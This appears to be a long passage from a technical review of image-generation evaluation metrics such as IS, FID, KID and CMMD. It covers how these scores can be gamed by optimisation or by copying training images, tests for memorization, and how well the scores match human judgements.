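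Yang and colleagues also asked 17 people to compare grids of nine images and choose the one with higher visual fidelity, and collected 2,929 valid votes. In all three generator families, participants preferred the generators with extra training to the originals. But those generators had trained on all three sets of features, so the votes are not evidence that training on FID alone improves images. Participants still preferred real photographs to the strongest generator in the study, even though its FID was 0.77, less than half the 1.68 measured for the validation photographs.

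In a stress test, Yang and colleagues optimised the Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The generator reached an IS of 660 and an FID of 2.09, which would look excellent in a results table. But its images had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and its average ratio was 50.66, nearly four times as bad as before the training.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call this kind of failure "Fréchet hacking". They left pMF-B unchanged and learned a single pattern of noise to add to all its images. The pattern was plainly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They also tracked JiT-B while it trained on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its distance in Inception features, which FID measures, fell by 29.4%, while its distance in CLIP features, which the training did not use, rose by 8.5%.

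Gao and colleagues' remedy is to add a feature extractor that changes during training. It learns to make the distance between real and generated images as large as possible, while the generator learns to reduce it, much as in a GAN. Without restrictions, the extractor could multiply all its features by ten, which would multiply the distance by 100 without exposing any new fault. To prevent this, they rescale the features so that those of the real images have a variance of about one in every direction.

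For JiT-B, adding this extractor to the three fixed ones lowered FID from 1.00 to 0.79. The average ratio across three extractors not used in training (CLIP, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt) fell from 8.45 to 6.03. Training for longer on the fixed features instead, taking the same total time, made FID worse and left the average ratio at 8.63. These checks still compare only means and covariances, so they could miss faults that another kind of measure would detect. Even the best of the new models, with an FID of 0.74, had an average ratio of 2.50 on the three unused extractors.

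## Generators that copy their training images

A program that stores its training images and returns them at random can get an excellent score on all three metrics, because its pictures are realistic and varied and none of the formulas checks whether a picture is new. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) points out that tests such as IS, FID and MMD give good scores to a generator that produces only slight variations of its training images. Such a generator adds nothing to its developer's existing data, and it can expose private or copyrighted images.

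### Why a copy scores well

IS depends only on the class probabilities of the generated images, so a generator that copies the whole training set gets the same score as the training set itself. On ImageNet, copies should even score higher than new photographs. Vashist and colleagues found an IS of about 331 for training photographs, while Yang and colleagues found 232 for validation photographs. Inception-v3 was trained on the training photographs, which probably makes its predictions for them more confident, although differences in evaluation code may also contribute to the gap.

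A complete copy has the same mean and covariance as the training set, so its FID against that set is zero.

To analyze KID, suppose there are n training images. Let D be the mean of k(x, x), the similarity of an image to itself, and let A be the mean of k(x, x′) for two different images. D is larger than A because images are on average more similar to themselves than to one another.

Suppose the program returns every training image once, and the researcher compares the result with the training set. The KID estimate leaves out self-comparisons within a set, so the mean similarity within each set is A. But it keeps all n² pairs between the sets. In n of those pairs an image meets its own copy, with a mean similarity of D, and the rest have a mean of A. The mean between the sets is therefore A + (D − A)/n, which gives

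KID = A + A − 2[A + (D − A)/n] = 2(A − D)/n

This is slightly below zero, whereas a perfect generator that produces new images scores zero on average. Copying gets the better score.

Now suppose the program picks training images at random, with repeats, and the researcher compares them with held-out images. No generated image has a copy of itself in the reference set, so the expected similarity between the sets is A, as it is within the held-out set. Two generated images are copies of the same training image with probability 1/n, so their expected similarity is A + (D − A)/n. The rest cancels:

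expected KID = (D − A)/n

With D = 2.5 and A = 2.0 as illustrative values, the scores are:

| Training images | Exact copy, compared with the training set | Sampled copies, compared with held-out images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| 50,000 | −0.00002 | 0.00001 |

Bińkowski and colleagues computed KID on subsets of 1,000 images, and the standard deviation was 0.001 or 0.002 for most of their bedroom and face generators. The penalty for copying 500 images is no larger than this noise, and the penalty for copying 50,000 is at least a hundred times smaller than the noise. Their best bedroom GAN had a KID of 0.028, so a program that had memorized 500 bedrooms would have a much lower KID.

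This is awkward because researchers favour KID for small datasets, where FID's bias is severe and copying is a particular danger. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) note in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* that memorization occurs mainly when the training set is small or contains duplicates. The KID penalty grows as the training set shrinks, but there are usually fewer held-out images too, which makes the estimate noisier. On a dataset of a few hundred images, we would expect a KID near zero both from an excellent generator and from one that has memorized every image.

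### Why a held-out reference set is not enough

A generator that copies its training images can still score well when researchers compare its output with held-out images instead of the training set. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a "copycat" that outputs training images. Its Fréchet distance to the training set is zero. With 10,000 images, DINOv2 features and the test set as the reference, its distance was above zero but still lower than that of the best real generators.

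Stein and colleagues' results indicate how large an advantage copying gives. They used DINOv2 features to measure the Fréchet distance to CIFAR-10's training images. The test images scored 31.07, and PFGM++, the best of the 13 generators they tested, scored 141.65. The Fréchet distance is symmetric, so copies of the training images would also score 31.07 against the test images. The kernel distance (KID with DINOv2 features) was 0.00 for the test images and 0.17 for PFGM++.

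Comparing generated images with a held-out set does not detect copying, because the training images are also a random sample of the real data. If a program returns each training image once, its output has the same statistical properties as that of a perfect generator. A score computed only from the output and the held-out images cannot be used to distinguish the two, however many held-out images there are, so the calculation must also include the training images.

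Repeated images can reveal copying. If a program draws 1,000 images at random from 50,000 stored ones, about ten pairs will be identical, while a perfect generator should produce practically none. Arora and Zhang's test estimates how many distinct images a GAN can produce, but Bińkowski and colleagues found it hard to use for comparing models because people disagree about what counts as a duplicate. A program could also avoid repeats by working through its stored images in order.

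Vashist and colleagues also showed how few real images are needed for a good FID. Random samples of ImageNet training photographs, compared with the full training set, had an FID of 0.85 with 50,000 images, 1.37 with 30,000 and 4.13 with 10,000. Tripling the sample from 10,000 to 30,000 images divided the FID by three, so nearly all of the score is small-sample bias.

A generator that had memorized only those 10,000 photographs, less than 1% of the training set, could repeat each one five times to produce the usual 50,000 images. Repetition leaves the mean and covariance almost unchanged, so its FID would still be about 4.13, compared with 9.94 for BigGAN in Chong and Forsyth's test. Vashist and colleagues conclude that a low FID is not sufficient evidence that a model has learned the full distribution. They did not test a trained generator, so their experiment is not evidence that current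 generators get their scores by copying.

A generator that memorized 50,000 training photographs would get an FID of 0.85, about half the 1.68 that Yang and colleagues measured for the validation photographs. FID's bias should be about the same for both sets. Jiralerspong and colleagues suspect that Inception-v3 produces noticeably different features for the photographs it was trained on, which would give copies of those photographs a further advantage.

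### A competition that attracted copies

For *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021), Bai, Lin and colleagues ran a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The five best teams won $2,000 each, so teams had a financial reason to improve their FID. They trained generators on 20,579 ImageNet photographs of dogs, and each submission had to produce 10,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels. The code could run for at most nine hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, so teams could not bring in other photographs or pre-trained models. Over two months, 924 teams made more than 11,000 submissions.

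The organisers expected copying, so they scored the submissions with a modified FID, the Memorization-Informed Fréchet Inception Distance (MiFID). For each generated image, they find the training image whose features point in the most similar direction, and take one minus the cosine similarity as the distance. The average of these distances is the memorization distance, s. If s is below a threshold τ, they divide FID by s:

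MiFID = FID/(s + ε) if s < τ, and MiFID = FID otherwise

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and a generator has an FID of 20. Its MiFID is also 20 if its memorization distance is 0.3, but rises to 100 at a distance of 0.2 and 200 at 0.1.

During the contest, teams saw scores based on Inception-v3. For the final ranking, the organisers switched to NASNet, another ImageNet classifier, because it separated known copies from honest submissions more clearly. They also added other dog photographs to the reference set and chose the threshold only after submissions closed.

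Bai and colleagues then read the code of the 1,000 best submissions. Almost all those they removed had copied the training images on purpose, in four ways:

- Some submissions cropped, warped or blended the training photographs, or added noise to them.
- Others trained a network to turn each of a list of codes into one particular training photograph.
- Autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, received the training photographs as input. The slight loss of detail helped them to avoid the penalty.
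- "Memorization GANs" looked like ordinary GANs. Their discriminator first learned to recognise the training photographs, and then the generator learned to satisfy it.

The copies had the best FIDs. The memorization GANs provoked a long debate about whether to allow them, and the organisers eventually banned them.

MiFID made the code review about five times faster but did not replace it. It penalised some honest teams, who could appeal, and missed some copies that differed enough from the originals. It also averages distances, which can hide occasional copying. If one image in ten is an exact copy and the rest have an average distance of 0.35, the overall average is 0.315, still above a threshold of 0.25. Bai and colleagues recommend MiFID for competitions but not as a general replacement for FID.

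Bai and colleagues also examined 500 legitimate submissions and found a correlation above 0.95 between FID and memorization distance, so models with better FIDs produced images closer to the training photographs. They interpret this as a sign of widespread unintentional memorization, which goes too far, because a generator that generates more realistic dogs also gets closer to real dogs in general, including those in the training set. They acknowledge this but reply that the correlation was also high among the top 100 submissions, where people could barely see differences in quality. Even so, the distances would be evidence of copying only if the generated images were closer to the training photographs than new photographs of dogs are.

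### Distances with a baseline

Meehan and colleagues test for copying by using held-out images as a baseline. They measure the distance from each held-out image to its nearest training image, then do the same for each generated image. If the generated images are systematically closer to the training images than the held-out images are, the generator is copying.

To decide whether a difference is due to chance, they use the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every generated image with every held-out one and counts the pairs in which the generated image is farther from the training set. For m generated and n held-out images, the count U should be about half of the mn pairs. Their statistic is

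Z = (U − mn/2) / √( mn(m + n + 1)/12 )

With 100 images of each kind, there are 10,000 pairs, so U should be about 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 409. If the generated image is farther away in only 3,000 pairs, Z is about −4.9, which is strong evidence of copying. A large positive Z means the generated images are farther from the training images than real ones are, usually because the generator is poor.

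A generator can copy some kinds of image and produce poor versions of others, and the two faults may cancel out in a Z computed over all the images. Meehan and colleagues therefore group similar images into clusters and compute Z within each cluster. For one generator of handwritten digits, Z was −8.54 in one cluster and +3.30 in another. Their overall score, called C_T, is the average of Z over the clusters, weighted by each cluster's share of the held-out images.

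*Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out, however, that a generator could copy in regions that the clustering does not isolate, and that the test guarantees detection only when copying occurs across the whole dataset. The paper acknowledges that the test worked well on many practical examples.

C_T also depends heavily on the feature extractor. For a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet, Jiralerspong and colleagues got −21.52 with Inception features, which indicates copying, and +33.63 with DINOv2 features, which indicates the opposite. It can also miss a few copies among many new images. PFGM++ had a C_T of +32.79 on CIFAR-10, but when Jiralerspong and colleagues ranked its images by how memorized they appeared, those at the top 1% mark were near copies of training images.

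Authenticity, a measure from *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021), tests each generated image separately and needs no held-out images. A generated image counts as a copy if it is closer to its nearest training image than any other training image is. The score is the percentage of generated images that do not count as copies.

The rule adapts to how crowded each part of the dataset is, but it wrongly labels many new images as copies. When a training image is isolated, a new image can easily be closer to it than any other training image is. In a two-dimensional simulation by Stein and colleagues, only 41% of the samples from a perfect generator counted as authentic. The percentage of authentic samples is therefore hard to interpret without the same percentage for new real images.

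### Feature likelihood and PALATE

Jiralerspong and colleagues wanted a single score that worsens when images are unrealistic, lack variety or copy the training set. They revived the idea behind the Parzen window estimate, but in feature space. Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) has four steps:

1. Compute the features of all the images.
2. Place a Gaussian bump on each generated image.
3. Adjust the width of each bump separately, so that together the bumps give the training images as high a likelihood as possible.
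4. Measure the likelihood that the same bumps give to held-out images. A low likelihood produces a high, and therefore bad, FLD.

The third step exposes copies. If a generated image is very close to a training image, a narrow bump gives that training image a very high likelihood. Jiralerspong and colleagues show that the best width shrinks in proportion to the distance between the two, so an exact copy gets a bump of zero width. That bump adds nothing to the likelihood of held-out images, so FLD worsens. A separate check, the generalization gap, is the FLD for training images minus the FLD for held-out images. A negative gap means the generated images fit the training set better than the held-out set.

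To compare FLD with the other checks, Jiralerspong and colleagues started with PFGM++ images and gradually replaced them with CIFAR-10 training images. In each run they applied one transformation, such as blur or cropping, to both kinds of image, so that quality and variety stayed roughly constant while copying increased. Only the generalization gap consistently detected the copying under every transformation. C_T missed it under the largest transformations, and otherwise detected it only when copies made up a substantial share of the set. Authenticity fell as copies were added, but never enough to flag a set.

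They also tried subtracting the generated images' Fréchet distance to the test set from their distance to the training set. The difference generally moved in the right direction, but it was small and fluctuated, so computing FID against both sets is not a reliable check either.

FLD depends more on fidelity and diversity than on novelty, unless every image is a copy. Jiralerspong and colleagues defend this priority by arguing that a generator that sometimes copies can still be useful. But readers cannot tell from a single number whether a model with sharper images also copies more. With Inception features on ImageNet, several generators had an FLD below zero, even though the formula is meant to give an ideal generator a score of zero.

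Dziarmaga, Kądziołka and colleagues (2025), in *PALATE*, also found practical problems with FLD. When they mixed training images into a set of generated ones, FLD jumped abruptly as the share of copies rose from 80% to 100%. It was also unstable with small samples, and computing it for 30,000 images exhausted their graphics card's memory.

Their alternative, PALATE, compares the generated images' distances from the held-out and training sets. The distance is an MMD with a Gaussian kernel and DINOv2 features. With equally large sets,

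PALATE = (distance from held-out images) / (distance from held-out images + distance from training images)

A generator that copies its training images has zero distance from the training set, so its PALATE is 1. If both distances are equal, PALATE is 0.5. Dziarmaga and colleagues interpret values above 0.5 as a tendency to memorize. A bad generator also scores about 0.5, because it is about equally far from both sets, so they average PALATE with a rescaled MMD to get an overall score.

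PALATE scores hardly vary in practice. All 12 trained generators in the main comparison scored between 0.4994 and 0.5058. PFGM++ scored 0.4999 on CIFAR-10, even though Jiralerspong and colleagues had found that it produced near copies of training images. Dziarmaga and colleagues attribute the narrow range to the small difference between the two distances.

The KID calculation above helps explain why that difference is small. The training and held-out images come from the same distribution, so adding copies to the output brings it closer to both sets. Only the matches between copies and their originals bring it closer to the training set than to the held-out set, and they are a tiny fraction of all pairs. PALATE should therefore approach 1 only when nearly all the output is copied. When Dziarmaga and colleagues mixed training images into PFGM++'s output, PALATE rose with the share of copies,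 but it worked poorly under severe distortions, as the other measures did.

### Tests of the memorization measures

Stein and colleagues tested authenticity, C_T and the percentage of overfit Gaussians (a measure from an earlier version of FLD). In their first test, a favourable case, they used a network trained on FFHQ faces to make eight sets of 30,000 images, ranging from entirely new faces to close reconstructions of training photographs. As the images got closer to the training photographs, C_T and authenticity fell clearly, but the percentage of overfit Gaussians rose only slightly.

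In this experiment every image in a set was copied to about the same degree, and the generator had no other growing fault. To separate copying from other faults, Stein and colleagues simulated generators in two dimensions. The real data formed five clusters, with 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points:

| Simulated generator | C_T | Modified C_T | Authentic samples | Overfit Gaussians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
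| Perfect | −0.23 | 0.05 | 41.2% | 60.1% |
| Produces only the centre of each cluster | −16.14 | −0.86 | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| Copies training points | −25.26 | −16.71 | 0% | 89.7% |
| Makes clusters 4.5 times too wide | 18.42 | 1.37 | 77.3% | 55.2% |

C_T wrongly indicates copying when a generator produces only the cluster centres, because the centres are surrounded by training points and so are closer to the training set than most test points are. Authenticity also falls in this case. It is highest for the generator whose clusters are far too wide, so maximising authenticity could make the images worse.

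Stein and colleagues' modified C_T measures how far each training image and each test image is from the nearest generated image, and indicates copying if the training images are closer. Cluster centres are about equally close to training and test images, so they no longer cause a false alarm.

The most damaging test used 13 real generators trained on CIFAR-10. Stein and colleagues recalculated the measures with test images in place of the training set. The generators could not have memorized these images, apart from some near duplicates of training images, so a measure of memorization should change sharply for the generators that copy most. C_T and authenticity hardly changed, so something other than copying must largely determine them. Stein and colleagues suspect that C_T responds to a loss of variety and authenticity to image quality. The modified C_T did better but still did not correlate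 well with the share of copies they had found by direct search. They concluded that none of the existing measures was reliable.

They recommend searching for copies directly, by finding the training image with the smallest pixel distance from each generated image and comparing that distance with the distances to other close training images. The comparison is needed because a picture of plain sky is close to many other pictures of sky without being a copy of any. An exact copy is much closer to one training image than to all the rest. The memorization ratio is the share of generated images that match a training image in this way.

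Stein and colleagues searched 100,000 images from each of 41 generators for copies of training images. On CIFAR-10, most generators had reproduced some training images exactly, and the more capable models tended to do so more often. On ImageNet, FFHQ and LSUN Bedrooms, they found no conclusive exact copies. Under 0.5% of the images from the ImageNet model DiT-XL/2 closely resembled a particular training photograph without matching its pixels.

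Direct search takes more work than computing a score, because someone has to choose how many neighbours to use for each dataset and inspect the matches by eye. A mirrored or shifted copy can also have a large pixel distance from the original. Searching by features can find such copies, but when Stein and colleagues tried this with DINOv2, most matches came from classes whose training photographs were extremely similar to one another. They therefore could not tell whether the model had copied any of them. They also did not design their search to detect images that combine pieces of several training photographs.

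## Comparisons with human judgement

Salimans and colleagues introduced IS as a substitute for human raters. One way to test IS, FID or KID is to ask people to judge images from several generators and check whether the score ranks the generators in the same order as they do. This mainly tests how well the scores measure fidelity, because people looking at one or two images at a time can't judge diversity or detect copied training images.

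### How researchers collect judgements

In a real-or-fake test, a person sees one image at a time and decides whether it is a photograph or a generated image. The human error rate is the share of wrong answers. If people can't tell the two kinds apart, they are guessing, and the rate is about 50%. In a paired preference test, a person sees images from two generators side by side and picks the better one.

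Some researchers also limit the viewing time. In the 2015 paper on Laplacian pyramid GANs, volunteers saw each image for between 50 milliseconds and two seconds. Short viewing hides small flaws, which helps to distinguish between weak generators whose images people would always recognise as fake given more time.

Paired tests are good at detecting small differences, but the preferred images may still look nothing like photographs. Comparing 13 generators in all possible pairs also takes 78 experiments. Real-or-fake testing takes 13, and researchers can add a new generator later, but the results depend somewhat on the generated images shown alongside the real ones. Stein and colleagues always drew their real ImageNet photographs from the same pool, but participants called 33% of them fake when the generated images were the most convincing in the study and 14.5% when they were the least convincing.

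A program that replays its training photographs would get the ideal error rate of 50%. The error rate can also improve when a generator loses variety. Stein and colleagues tested the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 at its usual guidance strength and at a much higher one. Participants found the strongly guided images more realistic, and the error rate rose from 28.6% to 33.0%. The researchers also computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. For 100 images of one ImageNet class, it averaged 15.9 for training photographs and 14.2 for the usual DiT-XL/2, but only 5.6 for the strongly guided version, 60% less than at the usual strength.

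### The original evidence for the Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers an equal mix of CIFAR-10 photographs and images from their best GAN, and asked them which were real. The workers were right 78.7% of the time. When the researchers kept only the 1% of generated images that scored highest on IS, accuracy fell to 71.4%, so these images were harder to recognise as fake.

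Salimans and colleagues wrote that IS correlates very well with human judgement but reported no correlation coefficient. When they compared versions of their GAN, they relied on their own impression of the images. The experiment with workers used a single generator, so it is weak evidence that IS ranks different generators correctly. It also did not test whether IS matches people's judgements of variety.

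The choice of raters also affected accuracy more than selecting images by IS did. The researchers were right more than 95% of the time, at least 16 percentage points above the workers, while selecting the best 1% of images changed the workers' accuracy by only 7 points.

### Forty-one generators and 1,036 people

Stein and colleagues ran a much larger real-or-fake test in 2023. They recruited 1,036 people and collected more than 207,000 answers about 41 generators trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, LSUN Bedrooms or FFHQ. At least 25 people judged each generator. Each person practised on 40 images and then judged 200, half of them real. Participants had no time limit, but took only three to seven minutes on average to judge the 200 images.

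Stein and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each choice, although Salimans and colleagues had found that such feedback changes results drastically. Stein and colleagues expected most of the learning to happen during practice, and in preliminary experiments error rates did not differ significantly between the first and second halves of the test.

A score's correlation with human judgement counted as strong if its size was at least 0.5 and it was statistically significant. FID met this standard on CIFAR-10, but none of the common scores based on Inception-v3, including FID, KID and IS, met it on the three datasets with larger images. The Fréchet and kernel distances ranked the generators almost identically when they used the same features, so KID had the same problem as FID.

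The table below gives rank correlations that we calculated from the published distances and error rates. A value of 1 means that ranking the generators by distance gives the same order as the participants' judgements, and 0 means no relationship. The last column uses the same Fréchet formula with DINOv2 features, which researchers often call FD-DINOv2.

| Dataset | Generators | FID | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 |
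| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| LSUN Bedrooms | 8 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| FFHQ | 9 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The strongly guided DiT-XL/2 lowers the correlation between FID and human error rate on ImageNet, because it had the worst FID of the eleven generators but the best error rate. Its poor FID is partly justified, since the generator had lost variety. Even without this model, the correlation is only 0.14.

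Most of the disagreement between FID and human judgement comes from diffusion models. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LSUN Bedrooms, people mistook diffusion models' images for photographs significantly more often than GANs' images, but FID often favoured the GANs. On LSUN Bedrooms, the diffusion model ADM and Projected GAN had nearly equal FIDs, 2.20 and 2.23, but their human error rates were 38.7% and 14.2%. On ImageNet, StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, had the second-best FID, 2.91, and the lowest human error rate, 15.3%. A latent diffusion model had a worse FID, 4.29, and a human error rate of 30.9%.

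Projected GAN's discriminator uses a network trained on ImageNet, which probably explains part of the gap. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had linked the use of such networks to misleadingly good FIDs.

Stein and colleagues found no evidence on ImageNet that FID favours GANs because their images are more varied, a quality the participants could not see. GigaGAN, for instance, matched the variety of the training photographs less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID than most of them. Participants were also no more likely to call unusual photographs fake than ordinary ones on ImageNet and FFHQ, so there was no sign there that human judgement penalises varied generators. There was a small effect for bedrooms, but it disappeared when the researchers removed the 6% of "real" images that people most often called fake, some of which came from computer-rendered scenes.

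### Which features agree with people

DINOv2 features largely correct the ranking on ImageNet and LSUN Bedrooms, but they don't improve it on faces. On FFHQ, StyleGAN2-ADA had a DINOv2 distance of 514.8, and a variational autoencoder (an older kind of generator that tends to produce blurry images) had one of 514.2. Yet people misjudged 21.5% of the images in the StyleGAN2-ADA test and only 8.8% in the autoencoder test.

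Stein and colleagues compared nine feature extractors and recommended DINOv2, partly because it agreed with these participants. They chose it and measured its agreement on the same data, so we should expect somewhat weaker agreement on new generators. However, the improvement on ImageNet is too large for that choice alone to explain.

Replacing Inception-v3 with ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on a larger labelled dataset with more classes, was not enough, because the resulting distance still responded to similarly narrow parts of the image. Distances computed with large CLIP and MAE networks, which were trained without class labels, matched human judgements much better than those computed with Inception-v3. SwAV was also trained without labels but did relatively poorly, so training without labels does not guarantee a good match. The smallest versions of CLIP and DINOv2 matched the participants'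 judgements less well than the larger versions.

### CMMD

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed changing both the features and the formula. Their CLIP-MMD, or CMMD, uses features from a large CLIP network, which learned from 400 million images with captions. They argue that these features suit the output of text-to-image generators better than those of Inception-v3, whose training photographs usually show one prominent object. CMMD is the squared MMD between real and generated features, multiplied by 1,000, with the kernel

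k(a, b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² / 2σ² )

Jayasumana and colleagues chose this Gaussian kernel because in principle it responds to a difference in any moment, while KID's cubic kernel responds to differences only in the first three.

With their settings, though, the higher moments hardly count. They scale every CLIP vector to length 1, which makes ‖a − b‖² equal to 2 − 2a·b, and they set σ to 10. The kernel is then a constant, about 0.99, times

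1 + a·b/100 + (a·b)²/20,000 + …

Expanding the MMD as we did for KID gives

CMMD ≈ 9.9‖Δμ‖² + 0.05‖ΔM₂‖² + …

where Δμ is the difference between the feature means and ΔM₂ the difference between the average products of two features. The first term has 200 times the weight of the second, so CMMD is close to a comparison of means.

Suppose real features are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, while a generator produces only two opposite points on it. The generator has lost most of the diversity, but both sets have their mean at the centre, and CMMD is only about 0.025. Moving the mean by a tenth of the radius, with no other change, would raise CMMD by about 0.1. CMMD can therefore change very little when diversity is lost but the mean stays the same. A smaller σ would give the higher moments more weight, but Jayasumana and colleagues kept 10 because the choice made little difference to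 the trends they observed.

Their human test compared two versions of Muse, a text-to-image generator. One ran all its refinement steps, and the other stopped early, which left its images visibly worse. Both started from the same random numbers, so each pair of images had similar content. Three raters judged every pair for 1,633 prompts, and a version won a pair if at least two raters preferred it.

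| | Full Muse | Stopped early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID and KID both gave better scores to the version that raters overwhelmingly rejected. Extrapolating FID to unlimited images did not correct the ranking, so small-sample bias is not the cause. CMMD ranked the versions as the raters did. It also gave the correct order when the same researchers damaged images by replacing random tokens.

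This is strong evidence that FID can fail badly, but it compares only two versions of one generator. The raters also saw images generated from a special set of test prompts, while the scores were computed on images generated from COCO captions. Because CMMD differs from FID in both features and formula, we can't tell from this test which change helped.

### Tests on text-to-image generators

Jia and colleagues tested more scores and more generators in 2026. They also proposed Codebook Histogram Distance (CHD), which compares images using tokens instead of feature vectors. A network turns each image into a sequence of 128 tokens from a list of 4,096. CHD then compares how often each token, and each pair of neighbouring tokens, occurs in real and generated images. The idea is that a network can rebuild an image from its tokens, so the tokens must retain texture and sharpness, which a classifier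 can learn to ignore.

They used two collections of human judgements. AGIQA has 2,982 images from six generators and about 125,000 ratings, and HPDv3 has 1.17 million comparisons between images. From HPDv3 they took nine generators and a set of real images. The rank correlations with the human scores are:

| Score | AGIQA, 6 generators | HPDv3, 9 generators and real images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FID | 0.26 | 0.65 |
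| KID | −0.14 | 0.52 |
| IS | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Fréchet distance with CLIP | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Fréchet distance with DINOv2 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| CMMD | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| CHD | 0.54 | 0.87 |

The AGIQA column is recalculated from the scores that Jia and colleagues list for each generator, because the correlations they report, such as 0.77 for FID and 0.83 for CHD, do not match those scores. With six generators, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be distinguishable from chance, so none of these results is conclusive.

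The HPDv3 correlations match the listed scores. With ten sets of images, the threshold for statistical significance is about 0.65. CHD and the DINOv2 distance are well above it, FID barely reaches it, and KID and IS fall below it. CMMD does worse than FID here, despite its success with Muse. It does about as well as the Fréchet distance with CLIP features, so switching to MMD seems to have helped little. The human scores run from −7.46 to 11.48, which suggests that they come from a model fitted to people's choices and not directly from ratings.

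Jia and colleagues also built VisForm, a collection of 210,000 images in 62 visual forms, from photographs to sketches and diagrams. Each image has at least three expert ratings. CHD's rank correlation with the ratings averaged 0.93 across 12 generators, while FID's agreement with them fell sharply on forms such as sketches and collages. CHD looks promising, but these results all come from the team that designed it.

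### What new features leave unchanged

A Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features is still symmetric and compares only means and covariances, so it cannot separate poor fidelity from poor diversity. It may also penalise a loss of diversity only slightly. The strongly guided DiT-XL/2 had the second-lowest DINOv2 distance of the 11 ImageNet generators (99.2, behind the usual version's 79.4), although its variety within classes was about a third of that of real photographs.

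Stein and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the theoretical faults of FID's formula matter little in practice once the features are good. The kernel distance compares one more moment than the Fréchet distance and has no small-sample bias, yet the two distances ranked the generators in their study almost identically. Their conclusion is reasonable for ordinary generators like those they tested, but not for generators that developers have trained to minimise FID itself.

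Scores still depend on the reference set when the features are changed. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally raised the images' scores from ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. FID also improved when the reference images were faces, but it got worse when they came from COCO, Flickr30K or ImageNet. The trend also varied with the reference set when the paper used KID, and when it used DINOv2 features.

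Lee and Kim traced two thirds of the rise in FID on COCO to simplicity of composition. The generated images were already simpler in composition than the photographs, and they became simpler still with more steps. The largest component of the DINOv2 distance reflected a similar difference. FID is measuring a real difference, but a person asked which image looks better has no reason to penalise a simple composition. The same mismatch may have contributed to the Muse result, which also used COCO as the reference.

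Changing the extractor also makes the score depend on how the new extractor was trained. Some generators now work in a feature space built from DINOv2, which could give them an advantage on a DINOv2 distance, much as ImageNet-trained discriminators can help GANs on FID. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) treats CMMD as the more independent check for one such generator. Yang and colleagues reduce the dependence by averaging over six extractors. On that measure, their best generator was still 1.89 times as far from the training photographs as the validation photographs were, although it had a better FID than the validation photographs.

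### FID as a common baseline

*GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) uses the DINOv2 distance as the main score for a new benchmark with 100 million training images and a reference set of a million held-out images. It chose this score partly because several generators already beat held-out ImageNet photographs on FID. None of the generators it checked did so on the DINOv2 distance, even those trained with DINOv2 features, so the newer score can still measure progress.

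Their comparison also illustrates why FID is hard to abandon. They had to leave out the diffusion model SiD2 because neither its weights nor its images were available, so nobody else can compute a DINOv2 distance for it. Its published FID is still usable. If researchers dropped FID, they could no longer compare new generators with many older results of this kind.

Reporting both FID and the DINOv2 distance is a sensible compromise. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) computes FID with the same set-up and reference images as an influential earlier study, then adds the DINOv2 distance. Once the images exist, the second score takes little extra time. Stein and colleagues extracted DINOv2 features from 50,000 images in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, though they want to replace Inception-v3 completely. If the two scores disagree about which of two ImageNet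 generators looks more realistic, their data favour the DINOv2 distance, but for faces neither score is a good substitute for asking people.

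## Medical scans and other images unlike ImageNet

Inception-v3 learned its features by telling ImageNet's 1,000 classes apart. That training encouraged features that distinguish dog breeds, but not features that detect a faint shadow on a lung. The features may hardly change when a medical scan loses a detail that would alter a diagnosis, and may change a lot with harmless differences, such as in overall contrast. Scans also vary much less than photographs do. Thousands of them show the same organ from the same angle in shades of grey, so the differences that matter are small.

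IS is the most vulnerable of the three scores to images unlike ImageNet because it is computed directly from the predicted probabilities of ImageNet's classes. It gives misleading results even for ordinary photographs that don't fit those classes.

### Photographs outside ImageNet's classes

In the comparison by Bińkowski and colleagues, real photographs of bedrooms had a lower IS than all eight GANs trained to imitate them. The GAN with the highest IS, 3.46, had the second-worst FID, 122. With CelebA faces, the real photographs did get the highest IS, but the score still ranked the three GANs in the opposite order from FID and KID:

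| Images | IS | FID | KID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD GAN | 2.61 | 20.55 | 0.013 |
| WGAN-GP | 2.72 | 29.24 | 0.022 |
| Cramér GAN | 2.86 | 31.30 | 0.025 |
| Real test photographs | 3.76 | 2.25 | 0.000 |

Bińkowski and colleagues saw fewer unrealistic faces from the MMD GAN than from the other two models, so the IS ranking is probably wrong.

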